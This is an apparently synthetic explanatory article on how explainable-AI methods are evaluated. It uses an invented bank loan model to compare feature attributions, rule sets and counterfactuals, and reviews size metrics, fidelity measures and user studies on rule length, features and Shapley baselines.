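# Evaluating AI explanations by what users want from them: user groups, measures and sample sizes

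## Explanations, the people who use them and the ways to evaluate them

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of computer science concerned with making the outputs of automated systems understandable to people. The field dates from at least the 1980s (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026, *Beyond Proxy Metrics*), but it became urgent only in the past decade, when hospitals, courts and lenders began to use models too large for anyone to read. An *explainable system* gives people an account, or explanation, of how or why it produced an output. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation as a presentation of some aspect of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms a human can understand. This deliberately broad definition covers both a page of rules about the whole model and one sentence about one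 decision.

Many authors use "explainable" and "interpretable" as synonyms. Others reserve "interpretable" for models simple enough to read directly, such as a short decision tree, and call an explanation "post hoc" when a separate method produces it for a model that people can't read directly.

### One loan system, four forms of explanation

Suppose a bank scores loan applications from four facts about the applicant and approves every application that scores 60 or more. The bank and its numbers are invented. With income and debt in thousands, the score is

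score = 62 + 0.5 × (income − 40) − (debt − 10) − 6 × (missed payments − 1) + (years in job − 5).

An average applicant scores 62. One applicant, whom the bank rejects, scores 50:

| Feature | Average applicant | Rejected applicant | Effect on her score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40,000 | 36,000 | −2 |
| Existing debt | 10,000 | 18,000 | −8 |
| Missed payments in two years | 1 | 2 | −6 |
| Years in current job | 5 | 9 | +4 |
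| Score | 62 | 50 | −12 |

A real credit model would have many more features, and they would interact, so no one could work out each feature's effect from a formula. The small version lets a reader check each explanation by hand.

The last column of the table is already a *feature attribution*, a number for each feature that shows how much it raised or lowered this output. For opaque models, researchers estimate these numbers. In *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of user studies, Ma (2024) names LIME and SHAP as two widely used methods. Both vary the inputs and record how the output changes.

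A *rule set* consists of if-then statements. For this bank, one rule might be "reject if debt is above 15,000 and the applicant missed two or more payments". This rule fits the rejected applicant but only approximates the model. Someone with the same debt, missed payments and years in the job but an income of 80,000 would score 72 and get the loan. The rule therefore has imperfect *fidelity* (sometimes called faithfulness), which is how closely an explanation matches what the model does.

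A *counterfactual* describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. If the applicant had owed 8,000 instead of 18,000, she would have scored exactly 60. There is usually more than one counterfactual. She would also have scored 60 with a debt of 14,000 and one missed payment. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed counterfactuals as a way for people to understand an automated decision, contest it, or change a future one.

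A counterfactual is harder to act on than to read. If the applicant moves to a job that pays 44,000 so that she can reduce her debt to 8,000, her years in the job fall from nine to zero. She then scores 55, and the bank rejects her again. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an applicant assumes that the advice will still hold when she is two years older.

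The last form is the *similar example*, a past case close to the present one and its outcome. Here it might be another applicant the bank also turned down, who had an income of 37,000, a debt of 17,000, two missed payments and eight years in the job.

Participants in the user study *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) saw versions of all four forms of explanation for loan requests. The similar examples were the three nearest cases in the training data, with the differing values highlighted. The researchers accepted a rule only if it matched the model's decision in at least 95% of the cases it covered.

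The division into four forms is a convenience. Nauta and colleagues sort explanations by format into fourteen types and leave out counterfactuals, because a counterfactual answers a different question but can take any of the other formats. Explanations of these forms also differ in scope. A *global* explanation describes the whole model, as a full rule set can, while a *local* explanation accounts for a single output, as the counterfactual above does.

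### An engineer, a loan officer and an applicant

Three people deal with the bank's loan recommendation system. An engineer maintains it and wants to find its faults. A loan officer sees its recommendation on each file, makes the final decision, and wants to know when to overrule the system. A rejected applicant wants to know what to change so that the bank will lend to her.

A person's *role* is their position in relation to the system: developer, decision-maker, affected person or, in other settings, regulator. Their *explanation goal* is what they want to know or be able to do as a result of an explanation. For simplicity, each role in the example has one goal, but a person in one role can have several. A loan officer might also want to learn how the model generally behaves, or to have something to tell a disappointed customer.

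Lending has long been the standard example. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) is the IBM Research paper that introduced the software toolkit AI Explainability 360. It matches forms of explanation to different people at a bank. A loan officer checking the recommendation on one customer sees similar past customers. A rejected applicant sees the few factors that could be changed. A bank executive, who cares more about the model's overall behaviour than about any one file, gets a simpler model that imitates the complex one. The toolkit's web demonstration, described in *AI Explainability 360* (2021), applies three methods to one credit model for a data scientist, a loan officer and a bank customer.

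These pairings come from reasoning about what each person needs, and designers sometimes disagree. *Generating User-friendly Explanations for Loan Denials using GANs* (2019) assigns the similar example to the engineer instead, because an applicant gains little or nothing from learning that their credit score resembled that of another rejected person.

### Better for what?

Suppose now that the bank's database is wrong and the rejected applicant never missed a payment. With the correct entry, she would have scored 62 and received the loan.

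The counterfactual about her debt is still faithful to the model, and it gives her a route to approval, though she would repay 10,000 unnecessarily. It is nearly useless to the loan officer because it contains no hint that the decision was wrong. The feature attribution is more useful to the officer, who can compare the six points deducted for missed payments with a clean bank statement in the same file. The engineer needs to know whether the error is isolated, and might learn most from a batch of similar cases that all turn out to come from the same branch. The three could each prefer a different explanation without any of them being mistaken.

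Kenny and colleagues build this dependence into their notation. For a purpose p, they write M_p(ξ) for the average performance that results when people work with explanation ξ. Explanation ξ₁ then ranks at least as high as ξ₂ for that purpose when

M_p(ξ₁) ≥ M_p(ξ₂).

Performance can't be compared without the subscript, because what counts as performance changes with p. When an engineer is improving a model, it is a property of the improved model, such as its accuracy. When a person and a system decide together, it is how well the pair performs. For a rejected loan applicant, it is the benefit of the recommended action, counted only if the applicant takes it. Kenny and colleagues also want "no explanation" among the candidates, since even the top-ranked explanation can leave people no better off than having none.

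Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing that explainability research has neglected its foundations, reach the same view by considering explanation quality. A counterfactual can match the model exactly but be worthless to the person who receives it, for example if it recommends being younger. A heatmap on a mammogram can correctly mark a lesion that the radiologist had already found, without helping with the diagnosis or the choice of what to do next. They conclude that no one can meaningfully assess an explanation without defining its purpose and the properties that purpose requires. In their survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 44% reported not knowing how to check the quality of an explanation.

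### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) introduced the usual way to classify evaluations, by who takes part and how close the task is to the real one.

In *application-grounded* evaluation, real users do real tasks. Researchers test explanations for a diagnostic model by having doctors make diagnoses, and test a system that gives homework hints by checking whether students score higher afterwards. At the invented bank, loan officers would decide actual applications with and without the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim also accept studies in which experts do a shortened version of the task, and recommend comparing the system's explanations with ones written by humans. They regard success at this level as strong evidence because it directly tests what the system is for. However, these studies are expensive and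 experts are scarce.

*Human-grounded* evaluation keeps people but simplifies the task, so that lay participants can do it. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest three designs:

- Forced choice: participants see two explanations and pick the better one.
- Forward simulation: participants see an explanation and an input, and predict what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct.
- Counterfactual simulation: participants see an input, an output and an explanation, and work out what would have to change for the model to give a different output.

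Counterfactual simulation comes closest to the rejected applicant's own problem. Forced choice measures only preference, which can depend on who is asked. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes an online survey in which 148 people picked the best explanations of how a neural network had recognised animals in photographs. ProtoPNet scored highest overall, with 1,045 points against 763 and 643 for the other two methods. Respondents who had used explanation methods before favoured it more strongly, while those without such experience preferred the runner-up.

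In *functionally-grounded* evaluation, researchers compute a formal property as a stand-in for quality, such as the number of rules in an explanation, without involving people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model in question, and acceptable when a method is still immature or experiments on people would be unethical. They left open which stand-ins suit which real applications. Nine years later, Stefanowski uses the same three levels and describes the functionally-grounded level as dominant in the literature.

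This division gives two kinds of score. An *objective metric* is a score that researchers compute from the explanation, the model and the data, without asking or observing any user. All functionally-grounded evaluation uses objective metrics. A *goal-specific measure* shows how well people achieve one stated explanation goal with a given explanation, so it needs participants. For the engineer, it could be the share of planted faults found; for the loan officer, the share of final decisions that are correct; and for the applicant, whether the change she proposes would win approval.

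*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 97 user studies, uses "objective" in a different sense. It counts forward simulation as a measure of "objective understanding", meaning that researchers score what participants can do instead of asking how well they think they understand. Because forward simulation is a test on people, it is not an objective metric in the sense just given.

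### How often researchers test explanations on people

Surveys such as that of Rong and colleagues repeat the finding that about one in five papers introducing an explanation method includes a user study. The figure comes from Nauta and colleagues, who examined 312 such papers from twelve computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these, 22% included a user study, and the share stayed near 20% from year to year. A third offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that look convincing. Among the papers with a user study, 23% recruited domain experts, or roughly one in twenty of all the papers.

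Moshkovitz and colleagues more recently reviewed 617 papers on explainability from the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR from 2023 onwards, and found user studies in 11%. Nauta and colleagues also covered conferences on computer vision, language, web search and data mining, so the lower figure doesn't show that the share has halved. When Moshkovitz and colleagues applied their procedure to the 2025 meetings of CVPR (vision) and ACL (language), they got 19% and 20%. They used a language model to answer yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed to do. Its answers matched their own in 88% of 25 spot checks, which is accurate enough to estimate a rough share but not to make fine comparisons.

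Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a far lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They searched the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract, and on reading those, the team found that 128 had tested anything on people, or 0.7% of the total. The search missed user studies in papers whose titles and abstracts had none of the search phrases, so 0.7% is closer to a lower bound than an estimate. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. However, their total includes any paper that mentions explainable AI in its title or abstract, even if it proposes no explanation method.

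The better-supported range for papers at the large AI conferences is therefore between one in ten and one in five. Neither Nauta and colleagues nor Moshkovitz and colleagues counted papers from conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common, and none of the three shares reflects how good the studies were.

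## Counting rules and features: how objective metrics score an explanation

Most papers that introduce an explanation method never test it on people, so they need other evidence that it works. One option is a *size metric*, an objective metric that counts the parts of an explanation, such as its rules or features, on the assumption that people find shorter explanations easier to understand. *Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Rosenfeld, 2021) combines two size metrics with two other objective metrics and proposes a formula for trading them off against accuracy.

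### Rosenfeld's four metrics

Rosenfeld imagines a company whose system detects cancer in medical images with 99.5% accuracy but gives no explanation. Radiologists are 97% successful, and they catch the cancers that the system misses. Together they could find every cancer if the radiologists knew when to trust the system. Rosenfeld proposes four metrics for comparing possible explanations: D, R, F and S.

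D is the difference in performance between the black-box model, whose workings people can't read, and the best transparent model. Rosenfeld subtracts an allowance, δ, from the black-box model's performance and compares the result with the transparent model's. If the black-box model is 99.5% accurate and the transparent one 95.5%, the black box is worth using only if δ is below 0.04. A hospital willing to give up three percentage points of accuracy for a model it can read should therefore keep the black box, while one willing to give up five should switch.

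D compares the two models' accuracy, which isn't the same as their agreement. Rosenfeld calls the models equivalent when δ is zero, but two models can each decide 90 of 100 loan files correctly and still disagree on 20, if they make their mistakes on different files. Only a measure of fidelity would detect that disagreement.

R is the number of rules in the explanation. Rosenfeld converts it into a penalty on performance:

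score = performance − λ × L

L = size − c if size is greater than c, and 0 otherwise.

Here size is the number of rules, c is the number of rules that carry no penalty, and λ (lambda) is the penalty for each further rule. With λ = 0.005 and the default c = 1, an explanation with five rules has L = 4 and a penalty of 0.02, equivalent to losing two percentage points of accuracy. With c = 5, the same explanation has no penalty.

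F applies the same formula to the number of input features. A feature that combines several raw measurements can count as one if the intended user understands it equally well. For example, an edge spanning many pixels in an image can be one feature. At the invented bank, the ratio of debt to income would be one feature for a loan officer, but arguably two for an applicant who doesn't know the term. *X-SHIELD* (2024), on a training method for explainable models, describes Rosenfeld's metrics as specialised in rule-based explanations. That is a fair description of R, but F also works for feature attributions, which contain no rules.

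S concerns *stability*, which is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Rosenfeld applies this idea to the data behind the explanation. Researchers resample the data several times with small changes, produce an explanation each time, and measure how similar the explanations are on a scale from 0 to 1. The penalty is λ × (1 − similarity). One suggested measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of items that two sets share by the number of distinct items in both. If one explanation at the bank lists debt, missed payments and income, and another lists debt, missed payments and years in the job, they share two of four distinct features, so the similarity is 0.5. With λ = 0.02, the penalty is 0.01.

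### The case for scoring explanations without users

Rosenfeld's argument starts from Rudin's (2018) point, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, that post hoc explanations can't match the model completely. An explanation that did would be a readable copy of the model, and nobody would need the original. If an explanation agrees with the model on 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and users can't tell which cases those are.

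An explanation model can produce the same outputs as the original model for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model to approximate COMPAS, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use race only indirectly, through age and criminal history, which correlate with it. D would not reveal this difference in reasons, because it compares only performance.

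Rudin's argument applies to explanations that imitate a whole model. A narrower explanation can be incomplete but exactly true, such as the counterfactual that the rejected applicant would score 60 with a debt of 8,000.

The next premise is that an explanation can do well in a user study without matching the model. Participants see the explanation but not the model's workings, so they may be satisfied with a false account. Rosenfeld borrows a dilemma from Rudin: an explanation that follows the model's logic could replace the model, but if it follows a different logic, it is unclear what the study has evaluated. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) gives a related reason to distrust inspection by eye: when a heatmap highlights an odd part of an image, the viewer can't tell whether the explanation or the model is at fault.

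This is a serious objection to studies that ask only about satisfaction, but a weaker one to goal-specific measures. If the bank runs each change that applicants propose through the real model, changes based on a false explanation will fail to win approval.

Rosenfeld also worries about confirmation bias, because researchers who believe in a method can design a study in which it succeeds. Rosenfeld goes too far in claiming that the four metrics can't suffer from this bias because they don't depend on the task or the explanation method. A researcher still chooses the metric, the data, λ and c, possibly after seeing the results. Dembinsky and colleagues add that methods for producing counterfactuals and rule sets often optimise the same properties that researchers later use to evaluate them, so a good score may show only that the optimisation worked.

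The remaining premise is that user studies are hard to run and may not be worth the effort. Rosenfeld cites an experiment with 3,800 participants in which more detailed explanations made people perform worse. That result favours short explanations, but researchers needed a user study to find it.

These premises justify checking fidelity much better than they justify counting. An explanation with two rules can misdescribe a model as badly as one with two hundred. For R and F, Rosenfeld relies instead on Occam's razor (preferring simpler explanations) and on psychology research that assumes relatively simple rules are enough to understand the world. Neither shows how many rules a particular person can use.

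Rosenfeld's proposal is more modest than the argument for it. The metrics can be used alone or with user studies, and their role depends on the goal. When an explanation has to show that a system is lawful, safe or unbiased, Rosenfeld expects a yes-or-no verdict, and an explanation that departs from the model's logic fails. When an explanation has to help a person decide, fidelity and simplicity are traded off against performance. Rosenfeld leaves suitable values of δ, λ and c largely to user studies, which the metrics were supposed to make less necessary.

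### The same two models, ranked for two readers

Suppose the bank has to choose between two rule-based models. Model A has 12 rules and an accuracy of 0.93, and model B has 4 rules and an accuracy of 0.91. The bank uses Rosenfeld's λ of 0.005.

If loan officers will read the rules between customers, the bank might set c = 5. Model A is seven rules over that limit, so it scores 0.93 − 0.005 × 7 = 0.895. Model B has no penalty and scores higher, at 0.91. If the readers are engineers who can spend an afternoon on the rules, the bank might set c = 12. Model A then has no penalty and scores higher than Model B, at 0.93.

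| Rules without penalty (c) | Score of A | Score of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.895 | B |
| 5 | 0.895 | 0.910 | B |
| 7 | 0.905 | 0.910 | B |
| 8 | 0.910 | 0.910 | Tie |
| 9 | 0.915 | 0.910 | A |
| 12 | 0.930 | 0.910 | A |

A size metric therefore depends on an assumption about its reader. Here c is the number of rules the reader can take in without extra effort, and λ is the accuracy worth giving up to spare the reader one more rule. Reporting a plain count of rules postpones these choices until someone has to weigh the count against accuracy.

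Rosenfeld suggests that c might be around seven, based on George Miller's 1956 psychology paper on the limits of human information processing, but calls for further studies for each goal and task. Rudin says people can handle seven plus or minus two things at once, and adds that sparse models are useful in some domains but not in others. The ranking of models A and B reverses within that range, so general psychology doesn't settle which one scores better.

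The ranking also depends on λ. At λ = 0.005, each rule above the limit has to add half a percentage point of accuracy to offset its penalty. With c = 5, model A scores higher than model B once λ falls below about 0.0029.

The rejected applicant doesn't fit either setting, because she doesn't need to read the whole rule set. She cares about the rule that led to her rejection and how many conditions it has. Dembinsky and colleagues list both versions of the metric, one that measures size for a single case and one that adds it up over the whole explanation.

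### What counts as one rule

Even the size of a rule set depends on what is counted. *A Scalable Two Stage Approach to Computing Optimal Decision Sets* (2021) gives an example of a rule set whose size is 3 if one counts rules and 7 if one counts all conditions and outcomes. *CFIRE* (2025), which presents a method for combining explanations of single cases into rules for a whole model, uses the total number of terms. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) adds up the conditions in all the rules and limits both that total and the length of each rule. *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* (2026) treats the number of rules separately from their width, which is the number of conditions in a rule.

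Counting conditions instead of rules can reverse a ranking of models by size. If model A has 12 rules with one condition each and model B has 4 rules with four conditions each, model A is larger by number of rules (12 against 4) but smaller by number of conditions (12 against 16).

The rule count R also depends on notation. Sabbatini and Calegari (2022), in *Evaluation Metrics for Symbolic Knowledge Extracted from Machine Learning Black Boxes*, start with two rules, "output is A if the colour is blue" and "output is A if the colour is red". Merging them into "output is A if the colour is blue or red" reduces R from two to one, although the reader still has to compare the colour with two values. Order matters too, because the fourth rule in an ordered list applies only when the first three don't, so a reader using it has to check four rules.

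Their larger example uses data from the Istanbul stock exchange. One method extracted six rules from the model, each predicting a fixed number. Another extracted two rules from the same model and matched its predictions more closely, but one of those rules calculates its prediction as a weighted sum of five market indices. Sabbatini and Calegari conclude that automating the choice between a long list of simple rules and a short list of complicated ones requires a measure of how readable a single rule is. They suggest letting users set the weights.

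The bank's own scoring formula is an extreme case. It can be rearranged into one rule, which approves an application if half the income, minus the debt, minus six times the number of missed payments, plus the years in the job, is at least 7 (with income and debt in thousands). This rule has perfect fidelity and no penalty under R. An engineer could use it immediately, but many applicants would find it less helpful than three or four plain sentences.

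### What researchers can settle without users

Dembinsky and colleagues, at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, put these metrics into a much larger catalogue. They found 362 publications that had introduced an objective metric or a variant of one, and sorted the results into 41 groups. Explanation size alone accounts for 51 of the publications, and Rosenfeld's c appears there as an optional "tolerance margin". The catalogue also assigns each group to one or more of seven desirable properties:

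- parsimony, or brevity
- plausibility, or agreement with human expectations
- coverage of all cases
- fidelity to the model
- continuity, which means similar explanations for similar inputs
- consistency when the method runs again on the same input
- efficiency of computation

Six common metrics show how much a calculation can establish by itself.

| Metric | Calculation | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
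|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Number of rules, conditions, features or words | Which of two explanations in the same notation is shorter | How short is short enough for a given reader |
| Sparsity | Number of features that an explanation uses or a counterfactual changes | Whether a counterfactual changes one fact or several | Which change is easiest to make |
| Coverage | Cases that satisfy at least one rule ÷ all cases | How many people would get no explanation | Whether the others find theirs useful |
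| Overlap | Cases that satisfy both of two rules ÷ cases that satisfy the first | How often two rules apply at once | Whether the reader knows which to follow |
| Output fidelity | Cases on which explanation and model agree ÷ all cases | How well the explanation reproduces the model's decisions | How much disagreement the purpose allows |
| Stability | Similarity of the explanations before and after a small change | Whether near-identical cases get very different explanations | Whether the difference affects what people do |

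*Sparsity* overlaps with size but isn't always the same. For the rejected applicant, a counterfactual with a debt of 8,000 is sparser than one with a debt of 14,000 and one missed payment, because it changes one feature instead of two, but it requires her to repay 10,000 instead of 4,000. A program can report both numbers, but only the applicant knows whether she has the money. Researchers can also check whether a counterfactual changes something people can't change, such as age, but someone first has to list those features.

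Measuring coverage as well as size shows when an explanation is small because it leaves out most inputs. As Sabbatini and Calegari point out, a single simple rule with perfect accuracy is useless if it applies to a tiny fraction of possible inputs. Overlap is the share of one rule's inputs that another rule also covers, so it depends on which rule comes first in the calculation. If one rule covers 200 loan applications, another covers 100, and they share 50, the overlap is 25% for the first rule and 50% for the second.

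An explanation can score well on output fidelity but agree with the model for the wrong reasons, as Rudin pointed out. Another family of tests, with 75 publications in the catalogue, partly checks the reasons. Researchers alter the features that an explanation ranks highest and see whether the model's output changes as much as it should. The bank's feature attribution ranks debt first. Replacing the applicant's debt with the average raises her score from 50 to 58, while replacing her income with the average raises it only to 52, so the attribution passes on this comparison. The test is less reliable when a second feature carries the same information as the altered one, because the output may hardly change even though the model relies on both.

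Researchers haven't agreed on how to calculate stability. *Meta-evaluating stability measures* (2024) therefore tests the metrics on cases where the explanation's true robustness is already known, so a wrong score can be traced to the metric. Dembinsky and colleagues note that a method that gives the same explanation for every input would score perfectly on stability and very well on brevity, but the explanation would probably be false. They treat fidelity as the foundation for the other properties, and they conclude that scores for brevity and plausibility can't replace asking people whether an explanation helps.

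One experiment shows how these metrics behave together. Vilone and Longo (2021), in *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods*, trained neural networks on 15 public data sets, used five methods to extract rules from each network, and scored the rule sets on eight objective metrics. For the Adult data set, where the task is to predict from US census records whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, the methods produced very different explanations of the same network:

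| Method | Rules | Average conditions per rule | Fidelity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5Rule-PANE | 1,152 | 16.5 | 0.98 | 0.811 |
| REFNE | 822 | 2.0 | 0.48 | 0.475 |
| TREPAN | 9 | 4.6 | 0.90 | 0.810 |
| RxREN | 4 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.752 |
| RxNCM | 2 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.244 |

Some of these comparisons can be settled without testing users. REFNE has about ninety times as many rules as TREPAN and roughly half the fidelity, so it is hard to imagine a reader who would be better served by REFNE. TREPAN also scores better than C4.5Rule-PANE on Rosenfeld's formula for almost any realistic reader. C4.5Rule-PANE is more accurate by 0.0015 but has 1,143 more rules, so with c at nine or below, it scores better only if λ is less than about 0.0000013.

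However, C4.5Rule-PANE matches the network on 98% of cases, compared with 90% for TREPAN. An engineer who searches the rules with a program instead of reading them might accept a thousand extra rules to gain eight percentage points of fidelity, but 1,152 rules averaging 16 conditions each would explain nothing to a loan officer.

Vilone and Longo found no method that was consistently best across all eight metrics. On 14 of the 15 data sets, a statistical test on the methods' rankings showed no significant difference at the usual 5% level. The test gives every metric the same weight, which is another assumption about what the reader needs.

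Their data set on credit card clients in Taiwan shows that good scores can mislead. The task is to predict which clients will fail to repay, and RxREN reduced the network to one rule with one condition. That rule covers every client, overlaps with no other rule, agrees with the network on 92.5% of cases and barely changes under small changes to the input. But it predicts the same outcome for everyone. Only one of the eight metrics reveals this problem, by measuring the share of possible outcomes that the rules predict, which here is one half. The network predicted the other outcome, presumably default, for the remaining 7.5% of clients, who are the most likely to ask for an explanation.

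## Whether objective metrics predict what people gain from an explanation

An objective metric can replace a user study only if explanations that score better on it also serve people better. To test this, some researchers change one property of an explanation, such as its length, and record how people's results change. Others show people explanations from several methods and check whether the metric's scores correlate with people's results. Changing one property gives stronger evidence, because explanations from different methods differ in many ways at once.

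### Longer explanations take longer to check

Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, ran six online experiments with 100 recruits each. Participants saw facts about an alien, rules describing its tastes, and a recommended meal, and had to say whether the recommendation followed from the rules. Three of the experiments used medicines instead of meals. Because the recommendations were for aliens, participants could not rely on what they already knew about food or medicine. The researchers wrote the rules themselves to control their length. They analysed only people who had passed the practice questions, leaving 70 to 88 per experiment.

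The rule sets had 2, 6 or 10 lines. Each additional line added about 3.8 seconds to the response time for meals and 3.3 seconds for medicines, so a ten-line explanation took nearly half a minute longer to check than a two-line one. Satisfaction fell by almost 0.2 points per line on a scale from one to ten. Accuracy changed little. The instructions told participants to put accuracy before speed, so a harder explanation was more likely to slow them down than to cause mistakes.

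New concepts slowed people down more than extra length did. Some explanations introduced new concepts, such as a line stating that it is "windy" if the alien is coughing or checking the news. Each new concept added 8.4 seconds to response time for meals and 4.6 for medicines. Defining the concept on its own line, instead of spelling out its meaning wherever it applied, added a further 15 seconds for meals and 12 for medicines. In a follow-up, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), new concepts added around 20 seconds and extra length around 10. The number of concepts had a significant effect on response time for both meals and medicines, but the number of lines had one only for meals.

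Size metrics can miss the effort that a new concept adds, because the concept can make an explanation shorter. The invented bank could define a "strained" applicant as one with debt above 15,000 and at least two missed payments, and use that word in all its rules. Each rule would have fewer conditions, but a loan officer would have to learn the word and keep looking it up.

### Two features or eight

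Checking that an output follows from an explanation is only a small part of using a model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), the research with 3,800 participants that Rosenfeld cites, also measured decisions. In four experiments, lay participants used a linear model to help them estimate the prices of New York apartments.

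The main design had two versions of the model and two ways to present each. One version used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and the other used eight features. Participants saw either the model's formula and its prediction (a "clear" model) or only the prediction (a "black box"). Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment, and the two versions made the same rounded predictions on ordinary apartments, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

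In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. If m is the model's prediction, g the participant's guess at it and p the participant's own estimate, then

simulation error = |m − g|

deviation = |m − p|.

Suppose the model predicts a price of $1.2 million. If a participant guessed that the model would predict $1 million and then estimates the price at $1.1 million, their simulation error is $200,000 and their deviation is $100,000.

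The size metric correctly predicted which of the clear models participants would simulate more accurately. Participants with the clear two-feature model had the smallest simulation error. Those with the clear eight-feature model did worse than participants in the other conditions, most of whom had seen either a shorter formula or none.

Participants followed the clear two-feature model no more closely than the eight-feature black box. The sample was large enough to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so the study would probably have detected a large benefit. Participants would have been more accurate on average if they had simply copied the model, so deviating from it more was not a sign of better judgement.

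The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it valued this apartment at about $700,000 more than an otherwise identical one with a single bathroom. Participants who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than those who couldn't. The result held in the second experiment, which scaled prices down to typical American levels.

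The effect disappeared in the third experiment, in which participants estimated every price before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, except among participants warned that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, since people busy with a formula may not notice an unusual number of bathrooms.

That finding concerns whether people see the formula, not how many features it has. The number of features had no strong effect on whether participants caught mistakes. People with the two-feature model could also see six facts that it ignored and may have distrusted it for that reason, which could weaken the comparison with the eight-feature model. Even so, a shorter formula made the model easier to predict but didn't help people decide when to rely on it. A size metric doesn't distinguish between these two outcomes.

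### Whether people find shorter rules more convincing

A bank might also care whether people accept an explanation. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) call this plausibility in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*. They distinguish it from comprehensibility, which they define by how few mistakes people make when they apply a model to new cases.

In the study, 390 online workers made almost 3,000 judgments. To compare rule lengths, participants saw a short rule and a long rule that covered a similar number of cases, and marked on a five-step scale which was more plausible. The rules were about traffic accidents, quality of life in cities, film ratings or poisonous mushrooms, subjects that participants would understand without being able to check the rules.

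Participants showed no preference for shorter rules, and in two of the four subjects they preferred longer ones. Fürnkranz and colleagues link this to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed description to be more likely than a vaguer one that includes it. People's reactions also depend on what a rule says. In an earlier study they describe, people readily accepted that cities which have hosted the Summer Olympics offer a high quality of life, but were less impressed by a rule about cities with at least 18 bands and more than one airline founded in 2000.

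Because participants preferred long rules, a rule count can't replace a measure of acceptance, even though it predicts how long people take to check an explanation. Participants couldn't tell whether a rule was true, so their preference shows only what persuades people, not that long rules are better.

### Eight versions of one attribution method

The experiments so far concern rules and formulas, but many explainable systems produce feature attributions. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight versions of the Shapley value, the attribution on which SHAP is based. It measures how much the model's expected output changes when the value of feature i becomes known, averaged over every combination of other features that might already be known:

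φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, d is the total number of features, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known.

Calculating v(S) requires choosing values to stand in for the unknown features, and that choice can completely change the explanation. If the bank uses the average applicant's values, the rejected applicant's attributions are the ones in the table at the start: −2 for income, −8 for debt, −6 for missed payments and +4 for years in the job. If it uses zeros, they become +18, −18, −12 and +9, so her income counts in her favour instead of against her. Both sets are arithmetically correct. The first starts from 62, the average applicant's score, and the second from 53, the score of someone with zeros for everything, and both end at her score of 50.

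The eight versions differ only in this choice. Thirty-seven participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases from five data sets on fraud, credit, income and maternal health. For each case they saw the model's risk score, usually with a bar chart of the four features with the largest attributions and a few short written reasons. They decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing.

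The researchers also computed objective metrics for each version. They measured sparsity by dividing the sum of the attributions' absolute values by the square root of the sum of their squares, so a lower number means that fewer features dominate. With four features, this number ranges from 1 to 2. For the rejected applicant, it is 1.83 with average values and 1.93 with zeros. To measure faithfulness, they removed features from the input in order of attributed importance and tracked how quickly the model's confidence fell (deletion), or put them back and tracked how quickly it rose (insertion).

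Four of the eight versions show the pattern:

| What replaces unknown features | Sparsity (average rank, 1 is sparsest) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 3.97 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Cases with model outputs in a chosen range | 2.15 | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |
| Values drawn separately for each feature | 4.98 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
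| Values from cases that resemble this one | 5.68 | 0.16 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |

The last three columns are odds ratios. For clarity, a ratio above 1 means participants were more likely than average to call the explanation clear. The ratios for confidence and accuracy compare having the explanation with having none.

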